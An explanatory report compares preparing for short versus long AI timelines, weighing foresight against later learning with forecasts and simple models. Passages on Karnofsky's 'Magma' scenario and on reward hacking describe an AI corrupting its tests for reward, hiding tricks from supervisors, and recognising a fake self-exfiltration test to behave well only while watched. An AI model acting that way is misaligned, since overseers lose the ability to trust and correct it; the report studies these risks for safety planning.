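# Short and long AI timelines: present foresight compared with knowledge gained by waiting

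## What the question asks

Many people now study how to keep very capable AI under control, how governments should regulate it and how institutions might cope with it. None of them knows when it will arrive. If it arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so people can study it in advance, but they have little time. If it is decades off, they have plenty of time, but much of what they now believe about AI may not apply to it. Anyone dividing effort between these possibilities has to weigh the better foresight in the first case against the extra time in the second.

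Suppose two researchers start work at the end of 2026, one preparing for AI to arrive in 2028 and the other for 2046. The first can describe what she is preparing for in some detail. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, describes the world at three possible dates. If AI arrived by the end of 2027, it would come from one of today's leading American companies. Governments, and industries other than software, would still make little use of AI, and there would be no binding international agreement. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects a 2028 arrival to involve much the same technologies and companies as now, and probably the same US president. She can therefore experiment on current models and write detailed plans around techniques that already work. But she cannot learn much that takes years to learn. Ord estimates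 that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he lists PhDs, foundational research and new research fields among the projects that produce benefits only after several years.

The researcher preparing for 2046 cannot name the company that will lead, or even the country. For 2045, Forethought rates China and the United States about equally likely to be in front. She cannot name the methods either, since nine years before Ord wrote there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design those models use. But she has more time. Compared with an arrival in 2027, Forethought counts up to eighteen extra years of progress in fields such as mathematics, philosophy and mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes), perhaps sped up by AI assistants. Some of the dangers the note treats as serious, such as AI-assisted coups,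 have had in-depth public analysis only in the last few years, so two more decades could change the list of dangers.

She can foresee something about 2046, because some changes follow a pattern. Ord distinguishes these from random drift. For example, American export controls on chips give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and the later AI arrives, the more time China will have had to get good at making chips.

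### Probability and leverage

In this report, transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and later events would probably disrupt any that hadn't. The threshold is blurry. Ord compares "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the more common term, to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly prepare for from below even if they can't say at which step they entered it.

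A timeline is the time from now until transformative AI arrives. Short, medium and long timelines here mean about two, ten and twenty years. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's point that before ChatGPT, "short" could mean ten to twenty years, so a short timeline in an older text may be what people now call a long one.

Present foresight is how well people today can anticipate the AI that will matter and what would make it go well. Later knowledge is what people will learn between now and when that AI arrives. A researcher preparing for it to arrive in 2028 relies mostly on present foresight, while one preparing for 2046 has to count on later knowledge.

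Leverage is the good that an effort can be expected to do if a particular timeline is the true one. It is separate from the timeline's probability, and a planner needs both to calculate the effort's expected good. If p(t) is the probability of timeline t and L(a, t) is the leverage of effort a on that timeline, the expected good of effort a is the sum of p(t) × L(a, t) over all timelines.

An invented example shows why neither probability nor leverage is enough alone. Suppose someone gives the short timeline a 20% chance and the medium timeline 30%. One project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 1.5 percentage points, but only on the short timeline. Another would cut it by 1 point, but only on the medium timeline. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of its timeline gives 0.3 points for both, so on this count the projects are equally good, even though the medium timeline is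 more likely. Leverage has to be judged as if the timeline were certain, because someone who marks a project down because AI probably won't come so soon, and then multiplies by a low probability, counts the same doubt twice.

A fair amount of apparent disagreement about dates comes from mixing up the two inputs, likelihood and leverage. Ord observes that people who stress short timelines often mean that an early arrival would matter enormously and has a decent chance, while more conservative people mean that a later date is more likely. He holds both views. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor's estimates in the Forethought note cover only leverage, not the likelihood of each date.

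### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

When people say that "we know more" about one timeline than another, they may be talking about any of three things:

- **Knowledge today:** how much of what people now know applies to AI arriving at a given date.
- **Knowledge at arrival:** what is still useful of today's knowledge by that date, plus everything learned in between.
- **The value of an extra year:** how much one more year of work, done now, adds to knowledge at arrival.

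One of these can be higher with a short timeline while the other is higher with a long one. Suppose people now have 100 imaginary units of knowledge about AI. If AI arrives in 2028, 90 of those still apply and the world has learned 20 more, for a total of 110. If it arrives in 2046, only 30 still apply, but the world has learned 200 more, for a total of 230. If one researcher adds a single unit this year, and it loses its usefulness at the same rate as the rest, 0.9 of it still applies in 2028 and 0.3 in 2046. The world therefore knows more than twice as much at arrival in 2046, but three times as much of the researcher's contribution still applies at arrival in 2028.

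The result reverses if the researcher spends the year training students or opening up a subject, and their work adds four more units by 2046. The year is then worth 4.3 units on the long timeline. AI governance is an example of a subject that grew from such early work. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, which Ord had not heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

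People will understand AI better in 2046, but it does not follow that work on the long timeline should wait. It also does not follow that an extra year does the most good in the 2028 case just because people understand that case best. Either conclusion might be right, but both depend on what the extra year adds. Whether the advantages in foresight and learning offset each other, a question Daniel Kokotajlo took up in 2020, also depends on this. The knowledge gained in an extra year is also not a full measure of leverage, because the good it does depends on whether the people who build or govern AI act on it.

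### Aiming effort and choosing delay

"Waiting" can also mean either living through the years before AI arrives or deliberately delaying its arrival. A researcher or a charity usually cannot change the arrival date. They don't know when it will be, and can only choose which dates to plan for. If AI arrives in 2046, they will have twenty years to learn, whether or not they planned on it. The companies that train the largest models, and the governments able to regulate those companies, can also slow development to gain time to learn.

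Someone deciding which timeline to focus on needs to know what an extra year of work adds on each, while someone considering whether to delay AI needs to know how much more everybody would understand by the later date and what else would have changed. According to Forethought, the drawbacks of later arrival include more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power war before anyone has superintelligence to help prevent them, and probably more influence for authoritarian governments.

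A deliberate delay would also differ from a timeline that turns out long without one. Forethought expects a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) on longer timelines, partly because both would happen if improvements in AI were hard to find. A pause would postpone AI's arrival without making improvements harder to find, so it would not necessarily slow takeoff. But it might keep present foresight useful for longer, because the leading companies and methods would probably be more like today's after a two-year pause than after two years of development at full speed.

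By late 2026 people in the industry were discussing delay as a practical matter. In *AI #197*, a weekly survey of AI news, Zvi describes a second essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on pacing frontier development. The essay proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken alone. Forecasters have had to respond as well. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, announced that its forecasts now assume development as fast as is technically feasible. The group conceded that it had been unclear about this before, because its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns while some of its members explicitly assumed none.

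Anyone who uses such a forecast to decide where to direct effort has to adjust it for the chance of a slowdown. If full-speed development gives a 50% chance of arrival by some date, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays arrival past that date, the overall chance of arrival by then is 37.5%.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report that led many forecasters to move their dates earlier. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland,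 Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that speedup was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

Two other forecasts are widely cited. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of LEAP, a standing expert panel, and Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter predictions. The events being forecast differ a great deal. The table takes the LEAP panel's definition of AGI from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, and the two Metaculus questions from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and Longterm Wiki.

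| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody substantially slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
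| Forecasting Research Institute, survey of April–May 2026 | More than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, meaning AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, given that it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI: one system that does what a typical college graduate does easily, including SAT maths from a picture and a complex video game | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
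| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: passes a Turing test, has robotic abilities and scores highly on knowledge and programming benchmarks | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

The Metaculus dates are rough. Both are older than METR's report, and the range for general AI is more than eight years wide.

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. A company could automate its own research well before most of a panel agreed that AGI existed. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI, and AI Futures gives it roughly an even chance before 2028, while the panel's median is 2050. They therefore disagree by about two decades even allowing for definitions. The survey predates METR's report by half a year, which may explain some of the disagreement. The record of recent forecasts also gives some reason to discount the later date. Todd (2026),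 in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the past 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events, had done worse still, and the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. But 18 months is a short test for a forecast that runs to 2050.

The evidence for the early dates also has weaknesses. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers reached their figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI there completes far shorter pieces of real work than the influential forecasts project. His critique uses little or no Anthropic data, while METR's report concerns Anthropic, so they could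 both be right about the companies they describe. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they will come after 2027.

Forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 during that quarter. Ord takes the lasting disagreement among informed people as a reason to spread one's probabilities widely. His own median for transformative AI, given before METR's report, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. That distribution puts the chance of arrival within two years below 10%, so a person who shares it and still prepares mainly for the short timeline must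 believe that leverage is several times higher there.

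## The case that short timelines make present work better aimed

Effort might do several times more good on a short timeline partly because people can aim better at what they can foresee. Delaney calls this predictability in *What timelines to act on*. He thinks it is less clear what anyone should be doing now if AGI comes much later, after a deep slump in the field and without large language models.

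### What a planner can know about an early arrival

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a newcomer has little time to raise the money, hire the engineers and get the chips and electricity needed to overtake the leaders. A planner can therefore list the few companies likely to build it and talk to their safety staff. She can assume that they will train it roughly as they train models now, first on huge amounts of human text and then by rewarding answers and actions that people or automated checks approve of. She knows when the next elections fall, and she knows that the United States currently controls the chip supply chains, so American chip rules would affect most projects.

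Most plans depend on several of these guesses. Suppose a plan for outside inspectors to check a training run works only if the planner has correctly guessed the company, the training method, the type of chip and the government. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the plan has a 66% chance of fitting the world. If each has a 50% chance, the plan has a 6% chance. These figures are invented, and real guesses are not independent, because someone who is right about the company is probably right about its government too. This narrows the gap between the two cases, but even if the guesses were all right or all wrong together, the chances would still be 90% and 50%.

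Working on close, concrete risks may also be easier and more productive in itself, as tlevin argues in *Timelines to what?* (2026).

Some of what the planner for 2028 knows is reassuring. Forethought suggests that current methods might be unusually safe, because a model that has learned from human text already understands human values when its makers start training it to act on them. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not start with that understanding. The planner for 2028 can test how much it helps by experimenting on existing models, while the planner for 2046 doesn't know whether the AI she is preparing for will have learned from human text at all.

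### Two strategies built on this foresight

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the largest focus of alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue what people want) should be what he called prosaic AI, meaning AI that can do what humans do but involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Engineers would build it by adding computing power to the kinds of learning algorithm they already had and adjusting the details. He claimed only that this had more than a 10% chance of happening, which he thought was enough to justify the focus.

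He was answering people who thought that nobody could do meaningful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. He replied that if known methods might be enough to build it, researchers may already know what it will look like, and if they can't make progress now, they have a problem. He expected them to learn some things while building prosaic AI, such as which designs train best, but he didn't think a lack of that information was holding up alignment research.

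Christiano also gave an upper limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing the details. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which of several designs wins, and a researcher works on the likeliest one, which has probability p. Each hour of her work has probability p of being useful. If she knew the winner in advance, every hour would be useful, so she would be at most 1/p times as productive, or twice as productive if p is 50%. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were broad choices of architecture, and that there were few options.

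The same formula can compare timelines, although he did not use it that way. If the most likely design for 2028 has an 80% chance, not knowing the winner reduces the expected value of a researcher's work by at most a factor of 1.25. If the most likely design for 2046 has a 10% chance, the reduction could be a factor of 10. A researcher who bets on the wrong design may still get nothing, though a field can protect itself by spreading its people over several designs.

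Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting", from 2022, makes a similar assumption about the whole situation, not just the AI. It means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were going to arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky took the name from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if the vote were held today. He was trying to work out which projects deserved grants, and kept finding that actions that help on one view of AI do harm on another. For example, someone who mainly fears that a reckless rival will build transformative AI first may want a careful company to speed up, while someone who mainly fears haste wants everyone to slow down.

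Karnofsky offered the nearcast as a starting point for planning, not as a forecast. Once planners know what they would do if AI were about to arrive, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and how that would change their plans. They can also repeat the exercise every few years and see whether their conclusions hold up. He suspected that people would learn more this way than by refining a best guess about an arrival thirty years away, though he still called it a poor feedback loop. He also expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight.

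### One question worked through

Suppose an AI writes programs faster than people can check them. How can the company training it make sure the programs do only what they appear to do?

Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022) considers this problem for a fictional company, Magma, which leads the field and has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. Magma trains an AI on many different tasks and rewards it when human judges approve of the result. The company has between six months and two years to take precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

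Because Karnofsky assumes a specific training method, he can describe step by step how training might go wrong. The AI writes a program, and people and automated tests score it. Suppose the program secretly corrupts the testing software so that it seems to perform better than it does. If nobody notices, the AI gets a reward for cheating and becomes more likely to look for other tricks that its supervisors will miss. If the supervisors punish only the tricks they catch, they may teach the AI to hide the rest more carefully.

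Magma can break long programs into pieces small enough to judge, have a second AI look for faults in the first one's work, and examine the first AI's internal calculations for signs of dishonesty. It can also recheck a program that has already passed, using a hundred times the usual effort. If the recheck finds hidden cheating, Karnofsky thinks Magma should conclude that its methods are failing and warn others, rather than simply punish the AI and carry on.

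The other assumptions narrow the choices further. Magma can't make the world safe just by refusing to build the AI, because a less careful company may build it instead. The deadline also favors patching known security holes, which Magma can do much faster than it can develop a secure operating system. Someone planning for 2046 could list general virtues such as honesty, but she couldn't work out how the AI might learn to cheat, because she doesn't know how anyone will train it.

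People can now do more of this work than when Karnofsky wrote. He has since joined Anthropic, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin he said the field used to be mostly theorising, with little feedback, but now has plenty of concrete tasks ready for people with all kinds of skills. Anthropic benefits if people believe this, but it is also what we would expect if today's models resemble the AI that will matter.

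### Does the work still help if AI comes late?

People who favour preparing for short timelines often add that their work would still help if timelines turned out to be long, and they expect work aimed at long timelines to help less often if timelines turned out to be short. Methods for supervising AI whose output people can't fully check would be useful in 2028 and perhaps also in 2046, and so would good American regulation. Recruiting high-school students, or entering local politics in the hope of national office, would achieve very little by 2028.

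One reason to expect this asymmetry is that work meant for 2046 will be unfinished if advanced AI arrives in 2028, and half of a twenty-year project is often worth nothing. Work meant for 2028 may be out of date by 2046, but it can still leave behind trained people or a tool that someone else can adapt. Forethought also argues that researchers who come together to prepare for an early arrival can move on to other problems if it doesn't happen.

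Safety research can stay relevant after the systems it was written about have been replaced. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning before anyone had invented the transformer. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The program-writing AI that Karnofsky described six years later has the same problem, because it earns its reward by corrupting the tests. Some of the paper's authors also remain relevant, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

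In this case, the description of a problem carried over most clearly. Solutions must meet a stricter standard. Taylor (2016) holds that a solution will be useful in future only if it also works on systems much more capable than today's. That excludes any method that relies on the AI not knowing a fact it could discover or not thinking of a particular strategy.

Some safety tests would fail that condition. For example, a company might give its AI a fake opportunity to copy itself to an outside computer, and count the AI as safe if it doesn't try. This test is informative as long as the AI can't tell the fake opportunity from a real one. A more capable AI might recognise the test and behave well only for that reason. The test could therefore be useful for next year's models but useless for those of 2046. It could even become useless before 2028, because its value depends on how capable the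 AI is rather than on the year.

According to Forethought, buying shares in today's leading AI companies is also most valuable on a short timeline. A longer timeline gives the market more time to crash and other companies more time to overtake today's leaders, so a fund that had planned to spend the profits on safety could end up with much less money.

The asymmetry is plausible, at least for research, but it isn't enough to choose between projects. Suppose one project does 10 units of good if AI arrives early and 3 if it arrives late, while another does 1 unit if AI arrives early and 12 if it arrives late. The first keeps 30% of its value when the planner is wrong about the date, and the second keeps only 8%. Yet if early and late arrival are equally likely, both projects have an expected value of 6.5. The planner also needs to know how much good each project does in the case it was designed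 for.

Delaney also argues that if people prepare for 2028 and AI doesn't come by then, they still have time to work out a new strategy. But if they prepare for 2046 and it comes in 2028, they can't get the lost years back. This is a good reason to do urgent work first when the other work can wait.

But some long projects can't wait. Delaney makes an exception for plans such as building a community of researchers, which need years of steady effort and can't be rushed at the end. Forethought's examples include a strong AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to develop and would matter most if AI arrives late. Planners also risk postponing such work forever. If they still think in 2028 that AI may be two years away, they will have the same reason to put it off as they had in 2026.

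Transfer also depends on how specialised the work is. tlevin considers a master's degree in public policy a fairly flexible investment, because it stays useful across many possible AI arrival dates after the student graduates. A detailed study of how one company should test one kind of model is useful in far fewer scenarios.

### Knowing the builder without knowing the solution

A planner can know exactly who will build an AI, and how, without knowing how to make it safe. In his nearcast, Karnofsky assumed a particular company, training method and deadline. From these assumptions he could work out what to worry about and what to try, but he still could not say whether the precautions would work. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%.

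In 2016, Christiano thought that if prosaic AI appeared the next day, researchers would not know how to align it, because every approach was still a research project with an unpredictable timetable. Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI alignment, thought the task was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he expected AI resembling current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did. They disagreed about the same kind of AI, so knowing how it would be built had not settled how hard it would be to align.

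Even if MIRI were right, the foresight would have some value. Christiano pointed out that strong evidence that alignment was infeasible would be extremely important, because it would mean nobody could quickly catch up on alignment after building the AI. Companies and governments would then have to rely on agreements not to build or deploy it. They could act on that evidence only if researchers had studied the likely method beforehand.

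Foresight about governments has the same limit. A planner who knows which administration will be in office may be able to conclude only that it won't listen. Delaney gives this as one reason for working on longer timelines.

### When an early arrival comes as a surprise

AI could also arrive early because someone makes an unexpected discovery, rather than through the familiar methods the planner has assumed so far. Much of what she knew would then mislead her. The inspectors might be watching the wrong company, or checking for faults that the new kind of AI doesn't have.

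How much this should worry her depends on why she thinks AI might come soon. Suppose a sceptic gives familiar methods a 2% chance of producing transformative AI within two years, and an unforeseen breakthrough a 1% chance. If AI arrives in that time, the chance that it came from the breakthrough is one in three. Someone who gives familiar methods a 30% chance, and a breakthrough the same 1%, should put that chance at only about 3%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why the predictability argument is weakest for people who think current methods are a dead end. They can't simply say that AI is unlikely to arrive early and also be confident about what it would look like if it did.

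Christiano thought that prosaic AI was much more likely if powerful AI came relatively soon. That seems right for an arrival within two years, since people would have only that long to discover, test and scale up a new method. He also expected any advanced AI to use many of the same techniques as prosaic AI, so some alignment work should remain useful even if a new method is found. The evidence that changed forecasts in November 2026 was that current models were speeding up research at an existing company, which makes prosaic AI more likely.

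However, the same evidence implies that a lot could change in two years. At the 1.7-fold speedup that the AI Futures Project infers, two years bring as much progress as 3.4 years would without AI's help, and more if the speedup grows. Automated researchers might also find methods that human researchers had not considered. The planner could then predict the company and the date correctly but get the design wrong.

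The period after arrival is even harder to foresee. If AI arrives by the end of 2027, Forethought expects a fast takeoff, with little time to use human-level AI safely before far more capable systems exist. A safety method might work on the first transformative system and fail on its successor a few months later. Early arrival shortens the time between today's models and the first dangerous ones, but it may also leave people less time to adapt their methods afterward.

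Many important decisions may also come after the arrival. tlevin infers from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's views a roughly 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt endorsed a rough estimate that puts only 15% of the importance of decisions about AI before 2029, and 40% after 2036. People preparing for an early arrival know most about the companies and methods of the next two years. If Greenblatt is right, many of the decisions they hope to influence will be made later, in a world they can't describe much better than the planner for 2046 can.

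## The case that waiting brings more and better knowledge

Someone preparing for AI in 2046 can also draw on what she and many others will learn about AI before then, and much of what she needs may come from work that nobody has started yet. If AI arrived in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, there would be eight to eighteen more years of progress in subjects such as philosophy, mathematics and mechanism design, which Forethought treats as a major advantage of long timelines.

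MacAskill and Taylor expect the extra knowledge to make an AI takeover less likely, because it should help people align and govern AI. They also expect it to help with problems that would remain even if humans kept control, such as a handful of people gaining most of the world's power, or a society committing too early to values it would have rejected on reflection.

Their most concrete evidence is that two important dangers have been analyzed in depth only recently. One is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their say over the economy and politics as AI takes over their roles, without any revolt by the machines. A careful planner in 2016 could easily have missed both, and a planner today may be missing something just as important.

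The evidence is thinner for the academic subjects. The note names no result expected from philosophy or mathematics, and eighteen years is a short time in either. Progress in mechanism design is easier to picture, since someone might devise an inspection agreement that rival states would each have reason to keep. The example of coups is more convincing because the learning has already happened. But people may have noticed that danger because AI was becoming more capable, not because they had more time to think. If so, some of the same learning would also happen on a short timeline, only faster.

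Knowledge also has to reach the people who make decisions. A longer timeline gives governments more years to adopt AI tools that could improve their judgement, but it also allows more AI-written misinformation to spread and make agreement harder. MacAskill and Taylor only weakly expect the overall effect to be good.

### How extra years turn into knowledge

Early findings can redirect later work. Suppose 100 researchers split evenly between five approaches to making AI safe, and after two years one group proves that its own approach can't work. The proof saves no time if AI arrives that same week, but if AI arrives eighteen years later, the group's twenty researchers can put a combined 360 years of work into something better.

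Researchers also train new ones, and invested money can pay for more researchers later. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and finds it plausible that a similar pace could last another ten to twenty years. At those rates, the movement's resources would multiply by between 2 and 6 over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and by between 6 and 56 over the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045.

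The highest figure is hard to believe, because few movements grow by a quarter every year for eighteen years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord expected growth to level off once the people most naturally interested had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or collapse. Forethought accepts that the movement could fizzle out or drift, and suggests allowing for this by assuming a lower growth rate.

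Some problems have to be solved in sequence, a property Ord calls serial depth. He compares them to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Suppose a theory of how to control very capable AI needs four results, each of which takes five years and builds on the one before. A field that starts at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2046. If such AI arrives in 2036, the field will have only two of the four results, and hiring ten times as many people would not have changed that.

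It isn't clear how much of the important research has to be done in a long sequence of steps. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in his essay, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. Large numbers of AI researchers might also work through the steps faster. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if research is hard to divide among many workers, automating it would produce a slower burst of progress than the number of AI workers suggests, or none. AI researchers could still shorten each step by becoming more intelligent or getting better at choosing which experiments to run. The more someone expects that, the less she should worry about starting a long sequence of research late.

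The last years before very capable AI may also be more informative on a long timeline, because takeoff is likely to be slower. Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better AI software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Software improves fastest and will probably be automated first, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software, while a later one would depend more on factories, which take time to build.

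A slow takeoff gives people warning before they need solutions. Suppose a new kind of AI-assisted fraud appears when AI reaches human level, and a legislature needs eighteen months to respond. If takeoff lasts three years, the law passes halfway through, and legislators can still correct it. If takeoff lasts three months, the law passes more than a year after far more capable systems appear. During a slow takeoff, people could also use AI systems they already trust to study the problem and to monitor stronger systems they don't yet trust. Forethought expects warning to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent once they saw them coming, such as pandemics and wars. It expects warning to help less against a slow corruption of people's values, which many might not recognise as a problem.

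### Doing the right work at the right time

Even if a long timeline brings more knowledge, people still have to decide what to do at the start of the extra years. Ord's 2014 essay is about this decision for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He began with what he called nearsightedness, by which he meant that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it.

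Ord imagined a researcher who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI. She might later find that another risk or another part of AI safety mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she could have waited until she had a better idea. Other things being equal, work is therefore worth more the closer it is done to the danger. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

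But some kinds of work are more valuable when people do them early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction. It is much better to discover that a movement is focused on the wrong danger before it trains specialists to deal with it. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation more efficient, brings benefits in all the years that follow. Growth does too, and Ord thought that one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Work with serial depth, where each step depends on the one before, also benefits from an early start.

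These considerations can conflict even when the date is certain. Suppose a researcher knows that AI will arrive at the end of 2046, which gives her twenty years to prepare from the start of 2027. She wants to build a test that catches an AI hiding its mistakes. A test built in 2027 has a 10% chance of working on the AI of 2046, while one built in 2044 has an 80% chance, so she should wait until 2044 to build it.

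She could also take a year of training that would make her 10% more productive. If she takes it in 2027, she gains 1.9 years' worth of work over the remaining nineteen years, almost twice the time the training takes. By 2044, the same year of training would gain her only 0.2 years. If the test depends on a theory that takes three five-year steps to develop, she has to start on it at the beginning of 2029, before she can tell what the test will look like. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why "we will know more later" is a reason to postpone some tasks and not others.

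Ord concluded that the best career advice might change over the decades, from building the movement and setting its course, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Money, political influence and committed supporters are less affected by nearsightedness, because people can decide later how to use them. He made exceptions for early technical research that helps later work by showing whether a danger is real, giving the subject academic credibility or giving a young movement something to organize around.

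His advice depended on how much time he thought was left. In 2014 he cited a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. He concluded from this that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. His own median is now 2038, about twelve years away, so by his reasoning direct research should make up a larger share of the work today than it did in 2014.

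Nearsightedness is a reason to put off research on a distant danger if a researcher is free to work at any time. But if she can work only this year, it is a reason to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early, because she can better judge what work would help in them.

### What one more researcher adds

Forethought raises an objection to its own case, which is that after twenty years of learning about AI, the world may not need much help from any one person. Governments and philanthropists would have more time to notice the risk of an AI takeover and spend money on reducing it, and they would probably spend it more wisely because they would understand more. There may also be less risk left to reduce. In the extreme case, the world of 2046 handles the problem well and would have done so without that person's help.

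The objection matters much less to a government deciding whether to delay AI, because the government benefits from whatever anybody learns.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built on Ord's essay and tried to quantify this effect. He compared work aimed at AI arriving "soon" (within twenty years) with work aimed at AI arriving "later" (in the fifty years after that). He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard AI safety is. If it might take a hundred years of work or a hundred thousand, each doubling of the total work done adds about the same chance of success. One more year of work therefore raises the chance of success about a tenth as much after 10,000 years of work as it does after 1,000.

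If v is the value of a little extra work, p the probability of each period, n how relevant work done now would be, and r all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution, his model is:

v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon)

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked:

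| Quantity compared | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| All work done by the time of need, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done by 2015, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the "soon" problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the "later" problem, even though the researchers thought an early arrival much less likely. The difference is mostly due to crowding, since they expected the "later" problem to receive ten times as much work in total.

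This model leaves out the main reason to start early on a long timeline, which is that work done now can lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model, in which the work on each problem grows exponentially and raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher until AI arrives. The factors for the probabilities and the work already done multiply to 0.66, so work on the "later" problem is about one and a half times as valuable in this model. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

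Both results combine likelihood with leverage. Without the probabilities, work aimed at an early arrival has 15 times the leverage of work aimed at a late one in the first model, and 3 times in the second. Work aimed at a late arrival ranks higher in the second model only because the researchers thought a late arrival was about four and a half times as likely. Someone who now considers the two periods equally likely, and accepts the other estimates, would favour work aimed at an early arrival in both models.

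Exponential growth favors the long timeline less than one might expect, because everyone else's work grows too. If a field grows by 20% a year, it is 38 times as large after twenty years, and a contribution that also grows by 20% a year only keeps its share. A project gains from the wait only if it grows faster than the field around it. Work that founds a new subject might grow that fast, as Allan Dafoe's early work on AI governance did, but an ordinary year of teaching in a large field probably wouldn't.

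The estimates are too rough to settle the matter. At most eight people supplied each figure, and they disagreed so widely about crowding that, with the other inputs at their medians, the first model's answer ranges from about 0.5 to about 10 depending on whose crowding estimate is used. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

A newer version of the objection does not depend on more people joining the field. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay on AI strategy, starts from the expectation that AI will eventually do much of the research. Its guess is that the world's capacity for strategic research will be 100 times today's in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Work done now on a question that can wait until then might be worth a hundredth as much, or less. The essay therefore recommends postponing most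 work on topics such as space governance and the control of far more intelligent AI, and concentrating on decisions that people will face before the extra capacity arrives. It makes an exception for foundational questions that might need new theory and many years of sequential thinking.

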